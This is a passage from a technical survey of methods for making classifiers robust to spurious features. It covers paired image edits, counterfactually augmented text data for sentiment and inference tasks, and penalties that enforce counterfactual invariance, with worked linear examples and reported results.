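| Colour | Follow thickness | 85% | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| Thickness | Follow colour | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both | Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Editing colour alone protects the model against a change in colour, but makes it much worse when thickness is reversed. Without edits, colour and shape together could outweigh a misleading thickness, but shape alone is not enough once the model cannot use colour.

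Checking the model on more colour pairs would not reveal the problem, because its predictions never change within a pair. The colour edit is not what Wang and colleagues call an essential set, since no sequence of colour changes turns a thin 3 into a thick one. CSIB has an advantage because it edits whichever features the current model uses. After rejecting colour, it would test thickness if the next model relied on it.

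The same thing happens with real images. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car in training. The method takes features from a pretrained image model and computes how they differ between the two images in each pair. It then removes the directions in which the pairs differ most and trains a classifier on the remaining features. All the GRIT rows below use 256 pairs.

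| Pairs used | Background misleading | Object misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| Background only | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| Object only | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| Half of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

Pairs that varied only the background lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 68.4% when the object was misleading. Splitting the same number of pairs between the two features gave the best worst-group accuracy. Bai and colleagues chose the settings using validation data with group labels. They report that splitting the pairs helps less when the validation data resemble the training data.

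They also prove that if a linear classifier uses any unstable direction, even a single missed one, it is almost always wrong in some possible environments. These environments differ from training only in their unstable features, so the stable features keep the same relation to the label.

### Separating content from style

Pairs can also be useful before anyone has chosen a prediction task. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies what a model can learn from unlabeled pairs. It divides the hidden variables behind each image into content $c$, which is the same for both images in a pair, and style $s$, which can differ. Content may influence style. An edited image is then a counterfactual with the same content and a different style.

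They prove that a model can recover the content block "up to an invertible map". This means that the learned features are $\hat{c} = h(c)$ for some function $h$ that can be undone, so they contain all the information about content and no other information about style. The individual content variables may still be mixed together. One version of the theorem trains an encoder $\phi$, which turns an image $x$ and its edited version $\tilde{x}$ into features, to minimize

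$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\big\|^2 - H(\phi(x))$$

The first term makes the features of paired images agree. If the features depended on a style variable, they would differ in the pairs where that variable changes. But features that are always zero also agree perfectly, so the second term rewards high entropy, which forces the encoder to keep all the content. The information bottleneck instead rewards low entropy. Without pairs to identify the style, it has to discard information on some other basis.

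The theorem has several conditions:

- Content never changes within a pair.
- Every style variable changes in some of the pairs, though not necessarily alone, and can then move to any value close to the original.
- Every combination of content and style is possible in the original data.
- The image is a smooth, invertible function of continuous hidden variables.
- The user knows how many content variables there are.

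A style variable that never changes counts as content, even if the designer intended otherwise. In the digit example with colour pairs, thickness would count as content, and the theorem would guarantee that the encoder keeps it. Requiring every combination to be possible also rules out datasets like Waterbirds-100, where some combinations of bird and background never occur.

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested common image edits on computer-generated scenes containing one of seven objects. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the object from the learned features. Colour distortion alone gave a score of 0.42, and small crops alone gave 0.14, about what guessing among seven objects would give. Using both gave 1.00. With crops alone, the features recorded the colour of the background almost perfectly, because cropping does not change it.

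Changing the hidden colour variables directly and re-rendering the scene gave a score of 1.00 without any crops. Distorting the colours of the finished image is less precise and can produce colours that the original scenes never contain. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that this gives the encoder other constant properties to record instead of the object.

### Pairs from before and after an unknown change

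In the previous setting, the designer decides which variables can change. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) study pairs that show a system before and after a random intervention. The intervention can target any variable, including one that affects the label, and nobody records which one. The noise terms of all the other variables stay fixed.

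They prove that such pairs identify the hidden causal variables and the graph of causes between them, though some ambiguity remains about the variables' names and scales. With a row of dominoes, for instance, you can't tell from the data whether to number them from the front or the back, or whether to record each one as "standing" or "fallen".

This is much stronger evidence than a second environment, because it includes which example after the intervention belongs to which example before it. Suppose that two independent hidden features, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, each have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the input is

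$$x_1 = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

An intervention redraws the value of one hidden feature from the same distribution. The inputs have the same distribution before and after the intervention, so treating the new inputs as a second environment adds no information. But between each original input and its edited version, $x_1$ and $x_2$ change by equal amounts if $Z_1$ changed and by opposite amounts if $Z_2$ changed, so the differences lie on two lines, one for each hidden feature.

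Pairs can also reveal the direction of causation. If $Z_1$ causes $Z_2$, an intervention on $Z_1$ changes both, while an intervention on $Z_2$ leaves $Z_1$ unchanged.

The theorem requires real-valued variables and smooth, invertible mechanisms. Each intervention must directly affect at most one variable and cut it off from its usual causes, and every variable must be the target in some pairs. The method of Brehmer and colleagues recovered the correct causal graph from simulated images of a robot arm pressing lit buttons. It worked reliably for up to about ten variables, but was less reliable when the lights could only be on or off. They describe the setting as "currently far from practical", partly because real recordings are unlikely to hold the other noise terms fixed.

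### Choosing edits from causal knowledge

In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) study how much edits can help when nobody knows which features are spurious. They treat a label-preserving edit as an intervention on the input. For a linear Gaussian model with unlimited data, they prove that training on such edits never increases the error from hidden common causes of the input and the label. It reduces that error only if the edits change spurious features.

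This result is compatible with the digit example, in which editing colour lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 10% when thickness was reversed. The theorem concerns the total error from all spurious features, measured on inputs that have the same distribution as in training but are no longer linked to the hidden causes. That total can fall even if the model relies more on one unedited feature.

Akbar and colleagues recommend using many label-preserving edits, in the hope that some will change a spurious feature. On colour MNIST, small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position worked substantially better than no edits. This advice is reasonable for average performance, but the UrbanCars results show that it does not protect against the worst case.

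Someone who knows the causal graph can also use it to create new examples. Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping*, do this for models with additive noise by shuffling residuals, the parts of each variable that a fitted model does not explain. In the three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues, where $X_2 = Y + N_2$, exchanging the estimated values of $N_2$ between two examples would give each a new $X_2$ and leave its label unchanged. Gajewski and colleagues report more accurate predictions from the augmented data and support this with theory for linear Gaussian models. However, if the graph and the fitted models are correct, the new examples have the same distribution as the training data. They can help when data are scarce, but $X_2$ still predicts the label as well as before, so ordinary training would still use it.

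## What can be learned from edits that change the label?

Label-preserving edits work only if someone knows which features are spurious and can change them. The alternative is to change only what determines the label. To turn a bad review of a horror film into a good one, an editor might replace "awful" with "excellent" but has no reason to change "horror". If the training data include both versions, "horror" appears once with each label and no longer predicts the label, even though nobody identified it as spurious.

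Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data (CAD). It is less reliable than this example suggests, because if a text has several invariant features and editors change only one, the others also appear with both labels, and a model can learn to ignore them.

### The first experiments

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers on a crowdsourcing site to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They changed star ratings, inserted words such as "predictable", or put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. Each edit took about five minutes and earned 65 cents. The final dataset had 2,440 pairs of reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

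The table shows results for two of the classifiers. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, and BERT is a neural language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test reviews | SVM, edited test reviews | BERT, original test reviews | BERT, edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
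| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews does no better than chance on edited ones, where words like "horror" still point to the old label. Training on edited reviews alone teaches the reverse associations. The opposing associations cancel out in the combined data.

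The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same amount of training data. Replacing half the original reviews with edited ones lowers each classifier's score on original reviews by less than two points. On edited reviews, it raises the SVM's score by 33 points and BERT's by 9.

Edited test reviews are a favourable test because they come from the same editing process as the training data, so Kaushik and colleagues also tested the classifiers on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. With equal amounts of training data, CAD gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. For BERT, the gains were between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

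Their second task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI, the dataset they edited, has a known flaw: a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can get 69% of the answers right, because the people who wrote the hypotheses used telltale words. Workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis and kept the other unchanged, so the same hypothesis appeared with different labels. After training on the combined data, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 44%.

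Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that the edited examples improved accuracy on other inference datasets, but no more than a similar number of ordinary examples did. The edited data could also make models less robust on examples designed to be difficult. They conclude that if an edit takes as long to write as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

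### A causal explanation

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offers two causal interpretations of the editing process. In the first, features of the text cause the label, as when a reader judges a review. A model that measured those features perfectly would need no others, but real models measure them imperfectly and use correlated features to compensate.

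A small linear example shows this effect. Let a hidden cause $z$ influence both the causal feature $x_1$ and an irrelevant feature $x_2$:

$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y$$

If $z$ and the noise terms all have variance 1, least squares gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0. Adding noise of variance 1 to the model's measurement of $x_1$ changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.2. Editing the causal feature resembles an intervention on $x_1$, which breaks the link between $x_2$ and the label.

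In the other reading, the label (the reviewer's opinion) causes some of the words in the review. The editor imagines what the same reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion. Such edits also remove the correlation between the label and everything the editor leaves unchanged.

Both readings imply that the edited words carry the stable information. One experiment tested this by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing all the words that editors had changed lowered BERT's accuracy by 18 points on film reviews and 31 on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other words instead lowered it by 16 and 14 points. The edited and unedited words therefore mattered about equally for film reviews, but the edited ones mattered much more on Yelp, the new domain.

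Words selected by automatic methods, which estimate what a classifier relies on, did not show this pattern. The editors' understanding of the text therefore seems to add something that a trained classifier does not provide.

### Ideal edits in a linear model

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a linear model to explain why CAD helps in some tests and not in others. The paper calls invariant features "robust".

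Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model has one invariant feature, $x_r$, and one spurious feature, $x_s$. Each equals the label plus independent noise with variance 1. The average of $x_r^2$ is therefore 2, as is that of $x_s^2$, and the averages of $x_r x_s$, $x_r y$ and $x_s y$ are all 1. The least-squares weights solve

$$2w_r + w_s = 1, \qquad w_r + 2w_s = 1$$

so both weights are 1/3. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two features.

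An ideal edit subtracts $2y$ from the invariant feature, which moves it from one class average to the other. It leaves $x_s$ alone and flips the label. In the edited examples, $x_r$ is still centred on the correct label, but $x_s$ is centred on the wrong one. Over originals and edits together, the averages of $x_s y$ and $x_r x_s$ are both zero. The equations become

$$2w_r = 1, \qquad 2w_s = 0$$

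and the weights are 1/2 and 0. The edits have removed the spurious feature without changing it.

### When editors miss an invariant feature

Now add a second invariant feature, so that the features are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_s$. Without edits, each equation has the form $2w + w + w = 1$, so all three weights are 1/4. If editors change only $x_1$, the equations are

$$2w_1 = 1, \qquad 2w_2 + w_s = 0, \qquad w_2 + 2w_s = 0$$

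The weights are now 1/2, 0 and 0. The model no longer uses $x_2$ or the spurious feature, because both stayed the same while the label changed.

Joshi and He illustrate this with a hypothesis about two children who are eating. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". If every edit changes the verb, a model can learn to compare only the verbs, and it will miss the contradiction when "two children" becomes "three children".

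Incomplete edits can be at least as good as no edits. The table gives the accuracy of four linear models when the spurious feature behaves as it did in training, becomes pure noise, or reverses its relation to the label.

| Features edited | Weights on $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_s$ | As in training | Noise | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| $x_1$ in every pair | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
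| $x_1$ in half the pairs, $x_2$ in the other half | 2/7, 2/7, −1/7 | 84.1% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Both in every pair | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Editing only $x_1$ helps if the spurious feature reverses, but lowers performance by 3.5 points if that feature becomes noise. Dividing the edits between the two invariant features keeps both of them in use and gives the spurious feature a small negative weight. In each edited example, the unedited invariant feature and the spurious feature both still match the old label, so subtracting the spurious feature partly corrects for the unedited invariant one.

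Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a condition under which incomplete edits do worse than none. It measures error as the average squared difference from the output of the ideal invariant model, in an environment where the spurious features are noise. The squared length of the invariant features' mean vector is 1, as is that of the spurious features, and all the noise has variance 1. Let $a$ be the edited features' share of the invariant total. The proposition states that incomplete edits give the larger error if

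$$a < \frac{1 + \sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

This threshold is too high. The model trained without edits has an error of 1/6. For the model trained on incomplete edits, Joshi and He calculate an error of $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{1+a} - a$, but they leave out the covariance between the edited and unedited invariant features, which vary together because both follow the label. Including it gives

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

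This exceeds 1/6 only when $a$ is below 1/2. At $a = 0.6$, for example, the error is 0.125, so the incomplete edits help, although according to the proposition they should hurt.

When the spurious features become noise, the corrected rule is that incomplete edits do worse than none if they cover less than half of the invariant signal. If the spurious features reverse instead, the error without edits rises to 7/18 and the threshold falls to 1/8, so even quite narrow edits are better than none.

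### Tests by type of edit

To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. Lexical edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, and insertions only add words. Each training set had 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline set had 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, five times on each set and tested it on pairs of each type.

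| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Lexical edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

The model trained on lexical edits beat the baseline on lexical edits but fell below it on all five other types. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on lexical edits from 75.2% to 67.8% and accuracy on negation by 14 points. Phrase replacements transferred better, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the other changes.

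The linear model predicts the same pattern. On a test set of originals and edits to $x_2$, a model trained without edits would score 62%, one trained on edits to $x_2$ would score 84%, and one trained on edits to $x_1$ would score 50%.

The results were better on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training on lexical edits or phrase replacements raised accuracy on every type of edit. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation by 10 points but lowered accuracy on lexical edits and phrase replacements by two or three points.

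One reason for the difference may be that only 683 of the 9,427 BoolQ training examples were edits. When Joshi and He repeated the SNLI experiment with 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits, no model fell more than 1.5 points below the baseline on any type. Ordinary examples contain all the invariant features, so training on many of them stops a model from discarding the features that editors missed.

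The variety of edits also matters. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset with a wider range of texts, rose as the training set included more types of edit. Collecting more edits was less useful. CAD did better than ordinary SNLI data on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, perhaps because workers kept making the same kinds of change. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea in *NeuroCounterfactuals* and found that looser machine-written edits, which change more of the text, outperformed human-written minimal edits in some settings.

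### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

The edits so far have left spurious features unchanged, but real edits may change them. An easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is to insert "not". If many workers do this, "not" becomes a better predictor of contradiction. In the two-feature linear model, an edit that moved the spurious feature as far as the invariant one would produce examples with the same distribution as the originals, so both weights would return to 1/3.

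Joshi and He found that most SNLI examples with a negation word in the hypothesis were already contradictions, and that the edits increased this share. They then tested models on examples that have a negation word but are not contradictions. In one test, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on CAD. In another, it was 63.3% and 55.7%, respectively.

The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Among examples whose premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, a larger share were entailments in CAD than in the original data. It is unclear whether this made models worse, because models trained on either dataset scored below 10% on the relevant test.

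### Label-changing and label-preserving edits compared

In the earlier digit example, the model still relied on line thickness after training on pairs that differed only in colour. A label-changing edit would alter the shape and flip the label while keeping the colour and thickness. If colour matches the label in 90% of the originals, it matches in 10% of the edits and 50% of the combined data. Thickness also matches the label in 50% of the combined data, so a single kind of edit removes the correlation between the label and both spurious features.

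By contrast, label-preserving edits, such as causal invariant transformations, leave the invariant features unchanged, so training on them does not push a model to discard any of those features. In the three-feature linear model, requiring the same output when only $x_s$ changes gives the ideal weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

When the edits are incomplete, label-preserving ones can therefore increase a model's reliance on a spurious feature, as with thickness, while label-changing ones can make it ignore an invariant feature. Ignoring an invariant feature makes the model less accurate than it could be and unable to classify reliably when that feature alone decides the label. Label-changing edits can also be ambiguous. If an editor rewrites a whole phrase, the pair does not show which of the new words changed the label.

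Using both kinds of edit could cover some of these gaps. *SALAD* (2025) combines label-changing edits written by a language model with augmented data based on sentence structure. It selects the words to edit by part of speech, and treats a part of speech as causal if removing it lowers accuracy enough. But removing a useful spurious feature would also lower accuracy, so this test can't establish what causes the label.

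### Human-written edits and current models

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) still finds large gains from training a classifier with human-written edits. Adding the edits raised accuracy from 77.9% to 92.7% on film reviews and from 50.1% to 91.3% on edited reviews. For SNLI, edited hypotheses raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.4%, but edited premises raised it only to 42.3%.

These gains come partly from more data, since the augmented training sets were twice as large. The baseline was also weak, with scores on original and edited reviews close to those of the 2019 SVM and well below BERT's.

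Current large language models have much less room to improve on the film reviews. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four such models the review pairs from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton with only a written instruction. The models' balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally, was between 91.7% and 94.8%. BERT needed training on the edited data to reach similar scores.

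A model that relied only on what a review and its edited version share would give both the same label. It would always get exactly one of them right, so its errors within pairs would have a correlation of −1. Wang and Song found correlations between −0.10 and 0.10, so unedited words like "horror" are probably not the main source of error.

The models did worst on negative reviews that workers had edited to be positive, with accuracies of 78% to 90%. When all four models got a review wrong, the models often explained their answers by pointing to leftover negativity or sarcasm. Some of these errors may be due to faulty edits, since a worker who changes as little as possible can leave a review that still sounds negative.

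Research on training current models mostly uses edits written by other language models, and the gains can be small. In *Macro* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement on two multilingual classification datasets. Adding edits from the best of three methods gave a small further gain on both, but edits from another method lowered accuracy.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the fairest comparison from 2019 on a current large language model. That comparison tested human-written edits against an equal amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He's results suggest the edits would do poorly. On MNLI, BERT scored 0.5 points higher when trained on CAD than on ordinary SNLI data, but RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 3.8 points lower. A model that has already learned many invariant features from other text has less to gain from edits that highlight a few of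 them.

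## Can a model be made counterfactually invariant without counterfactual examples?

Edited examples can be expensive, and some are very hard to make. But a dataset often already records the variable that should not affect predictions, such as the genre of each film in a set of reviews. A designer can then train a model whose predictions are statistically independent of that variable, which often makes the model more robust. However, this independence does not guarantee that a particular prediction would stay the same if the variable changed, even with more data of the same kind.

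Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the goal a formal definition. Let $Z$ be the irrelevant variable, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to $Z$ means that the predictor $f$ gives the same output for every version of the input:

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'$$

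with exceptions that have probability zero. Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check this equation directly. Veitch and colleagues instead look for consequences of it that would be visible in ordinary data. These consequences depend on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

### Two causal settings

In the anti-causal setting, the label causes the input. An example is predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review. The reviewer's opinion determines much of the text, and the film's genre determines other parts, such as the actors' names. If fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than fans of horror do, genre also predicts the rating, so a model may change its prediction when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant".

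In the causal setting, the input causes the label. For example, a model might predict how many "helpful" votes a product review will get from people who have read it. The irrelevant variable is the review's sentiment. Sentiment may predict votes because of confounding, meaning that the two share a common cause. For example, book buyers might both write more positive reviews and vote more generously. Sentiment may also predict votes because of selection, meaning that the data collection favoured certain combinations of sentiment and votes.

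A counterfactually invariant model can use only the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect. Veitch and colleagues call this part $X_Z^\perp$. For each setting, they derive the independence condition that any invariant model must satisfy.

| Setting | Why $Z$ predicts the label | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Confounding or selection | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Input causes label | Confounding | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
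| Input causes label | Selection | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The last row also requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ are known, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label.

Under the condition in the first row, an invariant model should give five-star comedies and five-star horror films the same distribution of predictions. It may still give comedies higher predictions overall, because more of them have high ratings. The condition in the second row is stricter, and requires the distribution of predictions across all positive reviews to match the distribution across all negative reviews.

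### Penalties and what happens if they don't match

Veitch and colleagues enforce an independence by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. The marginal penalty compares all predictions for $Z = 0$ with all predictions for $Z = 1$. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label. Both penalties need only one training environment.

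Choosing the wrong penalty can make a model rely more on $Z$. Suppose half the reviews are positive, the opinion words reveal the label perfectly, and comedies receive 90% of the positive reviews and horror films 90% of the negative ones. A model that reads only the opinion words is always right, so it calls 90% of comedy reviews positive but only 10% of horror reviews. Its predictions satisfy the conditional independence but violate the marginal one.

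If the designer enforces marginal independence instead, a model that ignores genre can satisfy this constraint only by ignoring the opinion words too, which leaves it with 50% accuracy. A model that uses genre can reach 60%, for instance by classifying every comedy review correctly and labelling 90% of horror reviews positive, including all the truly positive ones. The marginal penalty therefore favours the model that uses genre.

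The opposite mistake can discard useful information. Suppose clear writing earns helpful votes and is unrelated to sentiment, but book buyers write positive reviews and vote generously. Among reviews with many votes, the positive ones got some of their votes from generous voters, so they are less clear on average than the negative ones. The conditional penalty would then discourage the model from using clarity.

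Veitch and colleagues assume that $X_Z^\perp$ is statistically independent of $Z$. When this assumption fails, even the right penalty can be too strict. For example, if experienced reviewers wrote both more clearly and more positively, the marginal penalty would discourage the model from using clarity, even though sentiment has no effect on clarity.

### Performance in a new environment

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training still has the lowest risk of any invariant predictor in a new environment. The result covers environments that have the same causal graph and the same share of each label as the training environment, and differ only in the confounding or selection.

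In the anti-causal setting, this holds without further conditions. In the causal setting, the association must be purely spurious and come from either selection or confounding, not both. If it comes from confounding, the effects of $X_Z^\perp$ and the confounder on the label must also be additive. They would not be additive if clear writing earned votes only from book buyers. Clarity would then matter less in an environment with few book buyers, and we could not tell from the training data how much less.

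The best invariant predictor does not always perform best in the worst case. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Length might then predict helpfulness votes in every environment, but a model that is invariant to sentiment cannot use length because sentiment affects it. Veitch and colleagues prove that the two predictors are the same if the association between $Z$ and the label is purely spurious and every value of $Z$ in the training data occurs with more than one label.

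Their experiments with BERT supported the theory. In one, they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the marks predicted the rating, then switched the marks at test time. The conditional penalty, which matches this anti-causal task, reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best and also lowered accuracy. In another anti-causal test, which swapped positive and negative adjectives, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

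### Why independence does not guarantee invariance

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their independence conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how large the gap is, using an example with only two binary variables: $Z$ and an outcome $Y$ that $Z$ may affect, which can stand for a model's prediction. In each case, $Y$ must respond to $Z$ in one of four ways: it is always 0, is always 1, equals $Z$ or is the opposite of $Z$.

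Suppose $Y$ is 1 in half of the cases where $Z = 0$ and half of the cases where $Z = 1$, so $Y$ and $Z$ are independent. Many mixtures of the four responses fit these data, including the following three.

| Always 0 | Always 1 | Copies $Z$ | Reverses $Z$ | Cases in which changing $Z$ leaves $Y$ the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

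In general, if the outcome is always 0 in a share $\lambda$ of cases, then it is always 1 in another share $\lambda$, and each of the other two groups has a share $\tfrac{1}{2} - \lambda$. The outcome therefore stays the same in a share $2\lambda$ of cases, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A randomized experiment on $Z$ would not distinguish the rows, because every row would produce the same two distributions.

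This applies even to a trained model that anyone can inspect, because the model determines only the prediction for a given text, and we don't know how the text would have changed. Suppose a model predicts a good rating whenever a review contains an exclamation mark, and half of comedy reviews and half of horror reviews contain one. The same people might use exclamation marks for either genre, in which case no prediction would change with the genre. Or everyone who uses them for comedies might leave them out for horror, and vice versa, so that every prediction would change.

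Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences bounds how often a binary outcome would stay the same if $Z$ changed, but the outcome's distribution can provide a bound. If the outcome is 0 in 90% of cases for both values of $Z$, their formula implies that changing $Z$ can alter it in at most 20% of cases, because it is 1 in only 10% of cases under each value.

The same question is disputed in fairness research, where $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex, counterfactual invariance is called "counterfactual fairness", and marginal independence is called "demographic parity". Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are nearly equivalent. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies with a counterexample. Suppose a person's measurement would be $X_0$ under one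 value of the attribute and $X_1$ under the other, and both have the same Gaussian distribution. A predictor that reports the measurement satisfies demographic parity. It is counterfactually fair only if the correlation between $X_0$ and $X_1$ is 1, which cannot be checked from data because nobody has both measurements. Silva concludes that parity implies fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

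### How rare are invariant functions?

Fawkes and Evans have a second negative result. When all variables are discrete, in almost all causal models the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use only inputs $Z$ does not affect. If $Z$ affects every input, the only invariant predictor is one that always gives the same output.

"Almost all" here means that a model whose parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Fawkes and Evans give one such exception, in which $X$ is 0 or 1 when $Z = 0$, and changing $Z$ to 1 adds 2 to $X$. $Z$ affects $X$ but never changes whether $X$ is odd or even. If the change added 1 instead of 2 in even a tiny fraction of cases, this invariance would no longer hold.

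However, real data do not come from randomly drawn models. In colour MNIST, the tint affects the colour of every pixel in the digit, yet the digit's shape can be computed from the pixels and does not depend on the tint. This is an exception in the technical sense, and the dataset's designers created it deliberately. The theorem is more worrying for text, where a change of genre or sentiment could affect any word and nobody knows exactly how.

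With enough assumptions, independence can be sufficient for counterfactual invariance. In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) use a weaker definition of invariance that compares distributions of predictions, given what is known about a case. They assume the causal graph is known and the observed variables determine the relevant noise terms exactly. These assumptions rule out the ambiguity in the binary example, where the same values of $Z$ and $Y$ fit two different responses.

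Quinzan and colleagues' condition also requires more than independence from $Z$. In an experiment with simple drawn shapes, where the irrelevant variable was horizontal position, the prediction had to be independent of horizontal position, scale, colour and orientation, given shape and vertical position. This comes close to specifying which features the model should use. They call their assumption about noise untestable, but argue that any method that guarantees counterfactual invariance needs assumptions at least comparably strong. In simulations, where they could compute the true counterfactuals, their penalty made predictions more invariant but usually somewhat less accurate.

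### What independence does guarantee

A model can be robust without being counterfactually invariant. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) proves that in the anti-causal setting, a model that satisfies $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ in training has the same risk in every environment that differs from training only in how $Z$ depends on the label $Y$.

The proof divides the data into groups by label and by $Z$. The model's risk within each group is the same in all these environments, and only the group sizes change. Conditional independence makes the risk equal for all groups with the same label, so moving examples between those groups does not change the total risk.

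For example, suppose half the examples have each label, and a model misclassifies 10% of those with label 1 and 20% of those with label 0, whatever the value of $Z$. Its error rate is 15% in every environment with this label balance. Another model misclassifies 5% of examples when $Z$ matches the label and 40% when it does not. Its error rate is 8.5% if $Z$ matches 90% of the time, but 36.5% if $Z$ matches 10% of the time.

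The first model may still fail many counterfactual tests. The cases it gets wrong under one value of $Z$ could be entirely different from those it gets wrong under the other. Changing $Z$ would then alter 20% of its predictions for label 1 and 40% for label 0, or 30% overall, without affecting its error rate. This matters to someone who wants to know whether a different sex would have changed a particular patient's diagnosis, but not to a designer who cares only about average accuracy in new environments.

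Constant risk can still be high, since a model that ignores its input satisfies the condition too. The guarantee also requires the causes of the input to affect it in the same way in every environment. For example, Makar and D'Amour's result would not cover a new hospital whose X-ray machines made pneumonia look different.

The penalty also needs training data with every combination of $Z$ and the label. If they always match, as bird and background do in Waterbirds-100, each label occurs with only one value of $Z$. The conditional penalty then has nothing to compare, so every model satisfies it. The marginal penalty would rule out any useful model. Surner and colleagues' method could still learn the right feature from that dataset because its edited pairs supplied the missing combinations.

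Where the combinations exist, the penalty may also help a model learn from fewer examples, even when the data contain no shortcut. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) reports this benefit for such penalties in both theory and experiments.

### Later applications and tests

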